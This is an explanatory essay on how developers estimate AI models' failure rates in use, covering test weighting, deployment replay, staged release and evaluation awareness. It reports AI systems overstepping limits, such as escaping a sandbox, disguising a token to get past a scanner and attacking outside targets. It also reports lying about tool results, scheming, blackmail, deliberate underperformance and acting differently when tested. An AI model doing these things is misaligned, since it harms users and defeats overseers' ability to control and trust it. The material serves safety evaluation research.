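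Engineers of driverless cars have used the method to reduce the hundreds of millions of test miles that ordinary driving would require. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to drive normally except at a few well-chosen moments, when they make a dangerous manoeuvre. They report that this cuts the required miles significantly without biasing the result. The weights can be calculated because the traffic comes from a statistical model of ordinary driving, which gives the probability of each manoeuvre.

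In 2023, Feng and his co-authors improved the training by removing uneventful driving from the data and keeping only the moments that demanded action, such as another driver running a red light, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for driverless-car research. They then tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, with simulated traffic around it. The evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. A gain of that size would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the weights correct only for the dangerous manoeuvres that the testers added. If the traffic model leaves out something real drivers do, or makes it too rare, the result will have the same error.

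No comparable model exists for what people will ask a language model, but the weights for its answers can be calculated because a language model assigns a probability to any text it can produce. Angell and colleagues keep the request fixed and sample answers from a version of the model modified to give harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one.

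The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeated questioning to reach about the same estimates, and could measure a harmful-answer probability of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It works only if the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can, because the estimate would leave out any kind it could never produce, however many samples the researchers took. Angell and colleagues avoid this by blending the original model into the modified one, so that it can still give any answer the original can. But a small sample can still miss answers that the modified model gives extremely rarely.

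Even a perfect estimate of the probability that one request gets a harmful answer does not give a failure rate in use. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. To estimate the failure rate, the company would also need to know what its users will ask and how they will word it.

### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict how the most dangerous request in a large deployment would compare with the most dangerous one in a small test. They measured each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. This probability is more informative than a pass or a fail because a request can have a measurable risk even if the model has not yet failed on it.

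The forecast relies on the largest of these probabilities following a regular trend. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the riskiest 1% each have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the single riskiest has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are −4 and −3, so the logarithm moves a quarter of the way to zero when the request is ten times rarer. If each further tenfold step does the same, the next two logarithms are −2.25 and −1.69. The company should then expect the riskiest of 10,000 requests to produce the behaviour about once in 180 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 49. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test, using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

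The researchers tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the results instead of just the highest.

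A factor of ten is still a wide margin for a release decision, since the true figure might be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. Most of the experiments also measured a convenient substitute for harm, the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of instructions. In a smaller test that sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

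The trend can break if the riskiest requests in use differ in kind from those in the test. If a new type of attack makes up one request in 50,000, a test of 1,000 requests will probably contain none. The ten highest values will then all come from familiar requests, and the forecast will miss the point where the new attack starts to produce the highest values. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test may be too small to capture the extreme cases and that their results depend on which requests it contains. They did not study changes in the type of request or attackers who adapt to the model. Their largest deployments were also only 1,000 times the size of the tests, while real ones can involve billions of requests. Forecasting on that scale means assuming the trend continues well beyond where anyone has checked it.

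Neither weighting nor forecasting can account for failures in conditions that the testers never searched. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods revealed failures that pre-release evaluations had missed. OpenAI suspended access to the model, then wrote new adversarial tests based on these failures, with tasks meant to match real ones in kind and length. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests also made it behave more safely in use, but the company could write the tests only after the model had failed.

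## Evidence taken from real use before and during release

A developer that has already released a model can use records of what users asked it to estimate what they will ask the next one. It can replay those conversations with the new model before release and later compare the results with real use. It can also release the new model to a few people first and observe how it behaves. Both kinds of evidence come much closer to the conditions of use than written tests do, but neither covers all of them.

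### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI describe a replay method called deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They randomly sample users' messages from recent conversations with the old model. For each message, they delete everything after it and have the new model write the reply. If they sample a user's fourth message about a tax form, for example, the new model sees all four messages and the old model's first three replies, then writes the fourth reply.

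An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the list, the researchers fix grading instructions, and a language model uses them to judge every new reply. The forecast is the share of replies it marks as misbehaviour. The researchers freeze the forecasts and, after release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model to see how far off the forecasts were.

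The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind, since the team reconstructed the earlier ones from old data. The team registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, the day before anyone looked at the outcomes. So the team could not have fitted the final forecasts to the results, although it finished them after the release.

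### What the forecasts got right and wrong

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real conversations selected because earlier models misbehaved in them. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 percent). When changes of every size were included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16. The summary in The Decoder gives the 92 percent figure without mentioning that it covers only the larger changes.

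The comparison has only thirteen cases. All of them concern disallowed content, because OpenAI had no comparable challenging prompts for the other categories. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so these prompts could not predict a direction, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. Excluding extremism narrows the simulation's lead to nine correct predictions out of ten, against seven for the challenging prompts.

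The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as 1.5 times, which means that a forecast for something that happens in 10 of 100,000 replies would typically be about 15 or 7. The errors for GPT-5.4 varied widely:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
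|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given an estimate that was off by a factor of about three.

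That simple assumption was hard to beat in general. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it had no overall advantage on the measure the team had registered:

score = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies graded and K is the number that showed the behaviour. A forecast gets a lower, better score if it made the observed count more probable. Averaged over all 20 categories, the simulation scored slightly worse than a forecast that assumed no change. A few common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation scored much worse on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools. These two differences roughly cancel, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

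The simulation beat the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but the developer learns which categories changed that much only after release, so it can't choose the better forecast for each category in advance.

Nobody outside OpenAI can check these figures against the private conversations, but the researchers published corrections that hurt their own method, which counts in their favour. After seeing the outcomes, they found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting this turned the method's small average advantage over the no-change forecast into a small disadvantage. They also fixed a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and they say the method's remaining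 advantage over those prompts is not a confirmed result.

The forecasts also apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic, because the sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It also leaves out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, the API through which other companies build products on the models, and every conversation with an attached file. The office-assistant company serves business customers who work with files, so it can learn very little about its own product from this study and would have to replay its own records.

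### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' conversations change after release, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation once GPT-5.4 was in use. This time GPT-5.4 replayed conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The error of the original forecast then splits into two factors:

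forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new ones) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate)

The first factor measures the change in conversations and the second measures the faults of the simulated environment. Suppose a behaviour appears in 10 of 100,000 simulated replies on the old conversations and 8 of 100,000 on the new ones, while the real rate is 20 per 100,000. The factors are 10/8 = 1.25 and 8/20 = 0.4, and the forecast is half the real rate. The two errors partly cancel, as some errors did in the study.

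The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was in the software that generated the replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it. This finding is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but cannot control what users ask. However, it comes from a series of similar models released a few months apart, and a model that people use very differently could shift the conversations much more.

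Behaviour varied from week to week even under a single model. For a typical category, this variation was larger than the change between successive models, but for the categories that varied most, the changes between models were larger. The most recent conversations may therefore make a better sample than several months' worth. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the model.

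An agent's environment is much harder to copy, because it includes files, websites and programs that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the simulation is meant to forecast. OpenAI's researchers therefore use a second language model to simulate each tool's output. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulation in only 11.6 percent of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, and the figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing. The original session is less useful when the new model approaches the task differently, so the simulation may be least reliable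 where the new model's behaviour is most novel.

OpenAI has since used the method on a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that researchers replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. A monitor flagged 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, and its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76 percent in the original sessions. OpenAI advises against treating the result as a direct measure of safety outside the company because customers and employees use the model differently.

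### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private records. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators offered free access to two older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish the chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, had recent models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with OpenAI's estimates from real traffic.

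The average error was roughly threefold, so a behaviour that occurs 30 times in 100,000 replies might appear to occur 10 or 90 times. That is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, since the real rates span four orders of magnitude, but less useful for choosing between models. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, the predictions were correct 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

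Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) either. Hiding the chain of thought from the grader raised the average forecast error for dishonesty and similar behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

WildChat did far worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic tasks, such as misreporting what a tool returned or claiming to have finished work that is not done. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. This seems to conflict with the average error of 3.6-fold, which covers eight categories including these six. But the figure of 37 is for raw errors, so a few enormous misses probably dominate it, while the other averages give such misses less weight. WildChat is weak in these categories because about two thirds of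 the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages, and hardly any resemble a long task with tools. The office-assistant company could learn something about its short chats from replaying WildChat, but almost nothing about the long tasks where it expects most of the failures.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four developers. Each model answered 10,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each answer contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from the auditing agent Petri, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. This is surprising because 3 percent of the WildChat sample is simple greetings, while Petri is designed to provoke deception, resistance to oversight and other serious misconduct.

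Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement and do not know which is right. The first is that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model acts when the stakes are high. If so, a developer could learn about rare, dangerous situations from common, harmless ones, which would be a very valuable linking assumption. The second is that Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as invented facts and excessive compliance, which also turn up in its dramatic scenarios. In that case, we can infer little about serious misconduct from the agreement.

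It is safer to assume the second explanation until somebody compares the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for serious misconduct alone. The two sets of scores also followed similar trends over time, and two measures that improve with each generation of models will rank the models similarly even if they measure different things. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of unlabelled models from their release dates, so some of the matching is uncertain. Their judge was an OpenAI model and may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

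### What past conversations cannot contain

Very rare harms are as easy to miss in a replay as in any other random sample. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has less than a 10 percent chance of including one, yet a service that handles a billion conversations would produce about 100 such failures. Importance sampling would help only if the old conversations include some that could trigger the failure.

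Records of past use don't cover new abilities or new uses. For example, if the office-assistant company connects its new version to customers' bank accounts, no past request will involve a payment. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show how well the method would work if a model's abilities suddenly expanded.

Records of ordinary use also contain few of the situations that bring out the worst behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in the GPT-6 Astra card, gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in the simulation in 60 of 499 runs. Replaying everyday coding work would rarely put a model in that situation.

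OpenAI's replay also stops after one reply, so it does not show what happens next. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked for a small program to delete selected data from a spreadsheet. The request was ambiguous, and the model's program deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user ran it and complained. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

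Sheahan uses such reactions to find failures after release. Language models search real conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse, then look for something the assistant did to cause it. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in these conversations as in others. The method can find kinds of failure nobody was looking for, but a user's mood is a poor guide to harm done to other people. In one case, the assistant had polished a message pressing somebody for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The search caught this only because the user seemed distressed, and it might have missed the same request from a cheerful user.

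### Releasing a model in stages

The remaining gaps are hard to close without letting people use the model. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a small group, monitors what it does, and widens access only if nothing serious goes wrong. Users can bring new requests and longer tasks that are missing from existing records.

A long-running model that OpenAI suspended in 2026 shows what real use can reveal. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, a closed environment for running programs, was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one searched for about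 an hour, found a flaw and posted its work. A ten-minute test would have recorded the same safe behaviour for all of them.

In another incident, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password, to reach other systems' private solutions. The model split the token into two disguised pieces that were rejoined when the program ran, and wrote that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own. In response, OpenAI added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it, and trained the model to retain its instructions for longer. OpenAI then restored limited access.

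OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks since then. How much this proves depends on how often people used the model and what share of failures the monitor would catch. If n is the number of uses, p the failure rate and d the share of failures the monitor catches, the probability of catching none is (1 − dp)^n. Catching none therefore gives an upper bound on p of about 3/(dn). If the office-assistant company gives its new version 3,000 long tasks and catches no failures, the bound is 0.1 percent with a perfect monitor and 0.2 percent with one that catches half. OpenAI gives neither n nor d. It did replay a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only minor incidents. But these were known failures, and the monitor may be worse at catching new kinds.

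Users in the first stage may also differ from later users. OpenAI's employees mostly want the model to work as intended, while a public release brings in users who want it to misbehave. A first stage without safety problems is therefore good evidence about further use by similar people on similar tasks, but the developer has to monitor each wider stage as well.

The main objection to staged release is that the test takes place in the real world. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's GitHub submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The effect was harmless and perhaps even useful, but it reached people who had not agreed to take part in a test, and OpenAI could not undo it. If the model had posted private data instead, withdrawing the submission would also have been too late.

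The company can estimate how many failures to expect during the trial. Suppose it ends the trial as soon as it catches a failure, and its monitor catches each failure with probability d. The expected number of failures is at most 1/d, however low the failure rate is, because a lower rate only makes failures take longer to arrive. The company should therefore expect at most two failures if the monitor catches half of them, and at most one if it catches them all. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a single failure would be. If the assistant misfiles a document, somebody can put it back, so a staged release can reveal such mistakes with little harm. If it could send a customer's payroll to a stranger, even one failure is too many, so before anyone tries the assistant on real work, the company needs other evidence or a safeguard that blocks the action.

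OpenAI handled Astra's first stage more strictly. In July 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then required Astra-based models to pass an alignment evaluation before any internal use and restricted them for an initial period. It also began monitoring every session with tools and alerting staff who can stop the work.

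How a developer responds to failures also affects how much the next stage can prove. Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for suspending the long-running model and publishing the story, but thinks it restored access without solving the underlying problem. He doubts that forgetting its instructions led the model to break out of its sandbox. In his view, the model prioritizes finishing the task over the limits its users set, and better monitoring only catches more of its attempts to get around them. OpenAI reports that the model behaved more safely in use after improving on tests based on the incidents, but OpenAI published no rates. To answer Mowshowitz, it would have to show that the model now tries to get around restrictions less often, including restrictions unlike those in the incidents.

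## Systems that were tuned on the tests or can recognise them

OpenAI wrote new tests from the failures of its long-running model and then improved the model's results on them. Most developers work this way, but the bounds so far apply only to a system that was finished before anyone tested it. If a company keeps adjusting its system until it passes, the good result comes partly from fitting the system to those tests, so it is weaker evidence that the system is safe in general. A system that can tell a test from real use raises a related doubt, because it may behave well only in tests. Either problem can arise even when the tests closely resemble customers' requests.

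### Adjusting a system until it passes

Developers run the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and use the results to decide what to train next. If they release the first snapshot that passes nearly everything, the released model will have good test results however it behaves outside the tests. If a deceptive model released by mistake would have a system card much like any other, a reassuring card is weak evidence against deception.

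At least two kinds of unsafe model could result in such a card. One has learned the tested situations as special cases and behaves as it did before in all others. The other detects that it is being tested and behaves well until it is released.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later snapshot, which Apollo had not tested. Anthropic expected that this snapshot would have done better in Apollo's assessment, which is plausible, but nobody outside the company had checked whether the improvement extended beyond the tests that guided the training.

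Choosing among finished versions does less damage than one might expect. Suppose the office-assistant company trains 20 versions, tests each on 1,000 randomly drawn requests and releases one that passes them all. If every version really fails three requests in 1,000, any one of them has a 5 percent chance of a clean run, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has a clean run is 64 percent. The company can correct for this by splitting its 5 percent allowance for error equally among the k versions. The upper bound after n clean tests is then roughly

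ln(k / 0.05) / n

With 20 versions and 1,000 tests, that is 0.6 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Even with 1,000 versions it would be only about 1 percent.

Training on the failed tests is worse, and no such formula corrects for it. Suppose the assistant fails 30 of the 1,000 tests, the company trains it on those 30, and it then passes all 1,000. The second result would be the same whether the assistant had learned to ask before deleting anything or to ask only in those 30 situations.

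Tests are meant to find faults so that developers can fix them, and such fixes need not make a system less trustworthy. Engineers who redesign a car's brakes after a failed test know why the brakes failed, so they can check that the new design removes the cause. The developers of a language model usually don't know the cause of a failure and have to judge a repair by its effects outside the tests. The safer behaviour in use that OpenAI reported for its long-running model is therefore better evidence of a real repair than the model's improved test results.

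Anthropic's researchers have defended the Opus 4 assessment on the grounds that they relied mainly on open-ended searches for bad behaviour and gave less weight to tests that had already influenced training. They also decided against training away the model's blackmail with examples of the same scenario, because they did not understand why the model did it and thought such a fix would be too narrow. But they accept that a developer who keeps training until its best search finds nothing will face the same problem a little later.

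### Tests kept out of training

A held-out test is one that developers keep out of training, and out of every decision about training, until the system is finished. Suppose the company has 300 held-out requests. If training on the 30 failures fixed only those 30, the assistant would still fail about 3 percent of new requests, and its chance of passing all 300 would be 0.97^300, or about 1 in 9,000. Passing all 300 would therefore almost rule out the possibility that training fixed only those 30 failures.

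The held-out requests must differ from the old ones in whatever the assistant might have memorised. If the company writes them from the same 40 templates with new names and dates, an assistant that has learned the templates will pass. To find out whether the assistant now respects restrictions in general, the company needs to test it on kinds of restriction that were absent from its training.

Held-out tests also become less useful with reuse. If the assistant fails and the engineers read the failed requests in order to fix it, those requests become training material and the company needs new ones. The tests stay useful for longer if the engineers learn only that the assistant failed. The formula for choosing among versions then gives a bound of 1.0 percent if the assistant passes all 300 requests at the first attempt, and 1.4 percent if it passes them at the third. However, the engineers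 don't find out what to fix.

Held-out tests, even when kept entirely out of tuning, offer no protection against a system that can recognise new tests as tests and behaves well in them.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. In the laboratory, a car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice to Volkswagen, the software recognised these conditions from the steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and ran the emissions controls in full only when it detected them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

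Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014, in a project for the International Council on Clean Transportation. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments or the driving were unlikely to have caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

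The cars would have passed the laboratory test however many times it was repeated. Europe was already preparing road tests, and made them compulsory for new models from September 2017. At first, cars were allowed to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. A road test is valid only within certain ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could still tune a car to run cleanly only within those ranges.

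Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detector on purpose. A language model can acquire one in training without anybody intending it.

### What recognition takes away from a clean result

Let r be the share of tests that a system recognises, and suppose that it always behaves well in those. Everywhere else it fails at rate p. It then passes a randomly chosen test with probability 1 − (1 − r)p, so the usual upper bound b applies to (1 − r)p, and

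p ≤ b / (1 − r)

After 1,000 tests without a failure, b, the upper bound on the failure rate across all tests, is 0.3 percent. If the system recognises 95 percent of its tests, the bound on p, its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test, is 0.3 / 0.05, or about 6 percent. About 50 passes by a system that recognises no tests would give the same bound.

The system may also mistake some real requests for tests and behave well in those. If f is the share of real requests it mistakes, its failure rate in use is at most

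b × (1 − f) / (1 − r)

With f at 20 percent, the bound falls to 4.8 percent. If f equals r, it returns to 0.3 percent. Testers can therefore let the system suspect some tests, as long as it suspects a test equally often in tests and in use, and the cases it does not suspect are equally risky in both.

This calculation assumes that the system misbehaves at the same rate whenever it fails to recognise a test. A more cautious system would misbehave only when it was sure that the situation was real. If no test can make it sure, it will pass all 1,000, just as a safe system would, so the passes provide no evidence of safety. Even a million passes would provide none, because every situation in which it would misbehave belongs to the uncovered share.

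### How often models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use (The Decoder, 2025). The models did much better than chance, but they guessed "test" too often. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic concluded that it urgently needed more realistic scenarios.

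The rates have risen since, although developers do not all count the same thing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares four of Anthropic's models. For each transcript, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state looked for signs that the model had taken the situation for a test, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signs were connected to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the choices became safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43 percent in the calculation above.

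OpenAI's models show a similar trend. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He says GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without mentioning them.

Models can become more likely to recognise tests during training that has nothing to do with safety. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed the o3 model through training that was meant only to make it more capable and included no alignment tasks. The share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned alignment testing rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. They suspect that reasoning about how a task is graded helps a model earn high scores in many kinds of training. In real use, they confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03 percent of ChatGPT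 replies and, for a different model, 0.01 percent of internal coding conversations.

Models are less likely to recognise tests built from real conversations. In their replay study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams and colleagues measured how often models detected an evaluation and how often they reasoned about graders or oversight. Both rates were similar in replayed and real conversations, and far higher in traditional tests. Replays that involve tools are easier to spot, as Astra's 9.6 percent recognition rate in the replayed coding tasks showed. By the formula above, however, a rate that low would raise an upper bound by only a tenth, if the model's reasoning revealed every case in which it recognised a test.

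Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, acknowledges that its methods for measuring whether a model recognises it is being tested are imperfect. Anthropic also warns that a model could deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce its monitoring.

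Schoen and Nitishinskaya give an example of how hard it is to tell why a model does not mention graders or oversight. In one of their tests, a model has a strong incentive to falsify a log. Between the end of capability training and release, the share of runs with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent, and the share with misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for good reasons or had learned to stop writing down what it noticed.

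To look for silent recognition, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use using the model's internal numbers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes could do this in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at a model's best layer would rank the test prompt as more test-like more than 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. But a model's internal numbers can differ between the two kinds of prompt without affecting its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separates three possible findings, none of which establishes the others: a change in behaviour, an internal trace of the distinction, and a feature that causes the change.

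A detector of silent recognition needs a positive control, just as a red team does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained for this purpose. The model produces a marker when it classifies a prompt as a test, but mostly leaves that recognition out of its written reasoning. It relies on ordinary cues in the prompt rather than a planted password, which makes it a fairer trial for a detector. The case is still artificial, and real models may hide recognition differently or not at all.

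### Which way recognition moves the results

Volkswagen's software made the cars look cleaner than they were, and several experiments have found that language models also look safer than they are when they recognise a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and o4-mini against covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. As The Decoder reported, the rate fell from 13.0 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the training also made the models mention tests more openly in their reasoning. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed those mentions and rarer when they added more. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model sees no sign of a test.

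*Value Leakage* (2026) examines how a model's own values bias its answers. The researchers added a sentence to each prompt telling the model that its behaviour was being tested. This sentence reduced the bias in almost all the models.

Recognising a test can also make a system behave worse. *Mysteries of AI Generalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of which could reward cheating. The model learned to cheat when it was working for a grade. On safety tests without grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment, it did things it had otherwise refused to do. A test that looked like a test would make this model seem more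 dangerous than it is in ordinary conversation. However, the model might be as dangerous at work as it seemed in the test if a customer uses software that scores its output.

A model's guess about what is being tested can matter more than whether it notices the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted suspicions in the reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, by whether the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions or testing its limits. On a set of risky requests, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of instruction-following. Testers who simply add up all signs of recognition combine cases that make the model look worse with cases that make it look better.

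### Six models that did worse in the test than in use

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with real use. Hsu and Arnesen studied how agents respond to a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle in the middle of a long task. They compared results on a test called "Respecting Warnings" with similar decisions in anonymised records of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

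All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Their reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones. So the test made the models look less safe than they were in use, even though they often recognised it as a test.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. They succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, compared with 22.8 percent where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1 percent. The wrong guess is understandable because a warning in a file resembles a planted instruction, which an agent that suspects an attack should ignore.

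These figures alone could be misleading, since harder cases might produce both wrong guesses and failures. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which they varied what they told the agents. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation did not change the results significantly. Stating the correct objective raised success substantially, and stating an incorrect one lowered it.

This shows that beliefs about the objective can change the results, but not that they explain the whole gap. If every attempt had gone as well as those with the correct guess, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 points, enough to close the smallest gap but not the largest. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the test cases only approximately match the real ones, so the warnings in the test may also have been harder to handle. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* (2026) treats this kind of mismatch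 as a separate problem. A model may believe that a test is real and still act differently in use, because the test represents the wrong situation. In the framework's example, an agent designs security systems in a convincing test but does a different security job once deployed.

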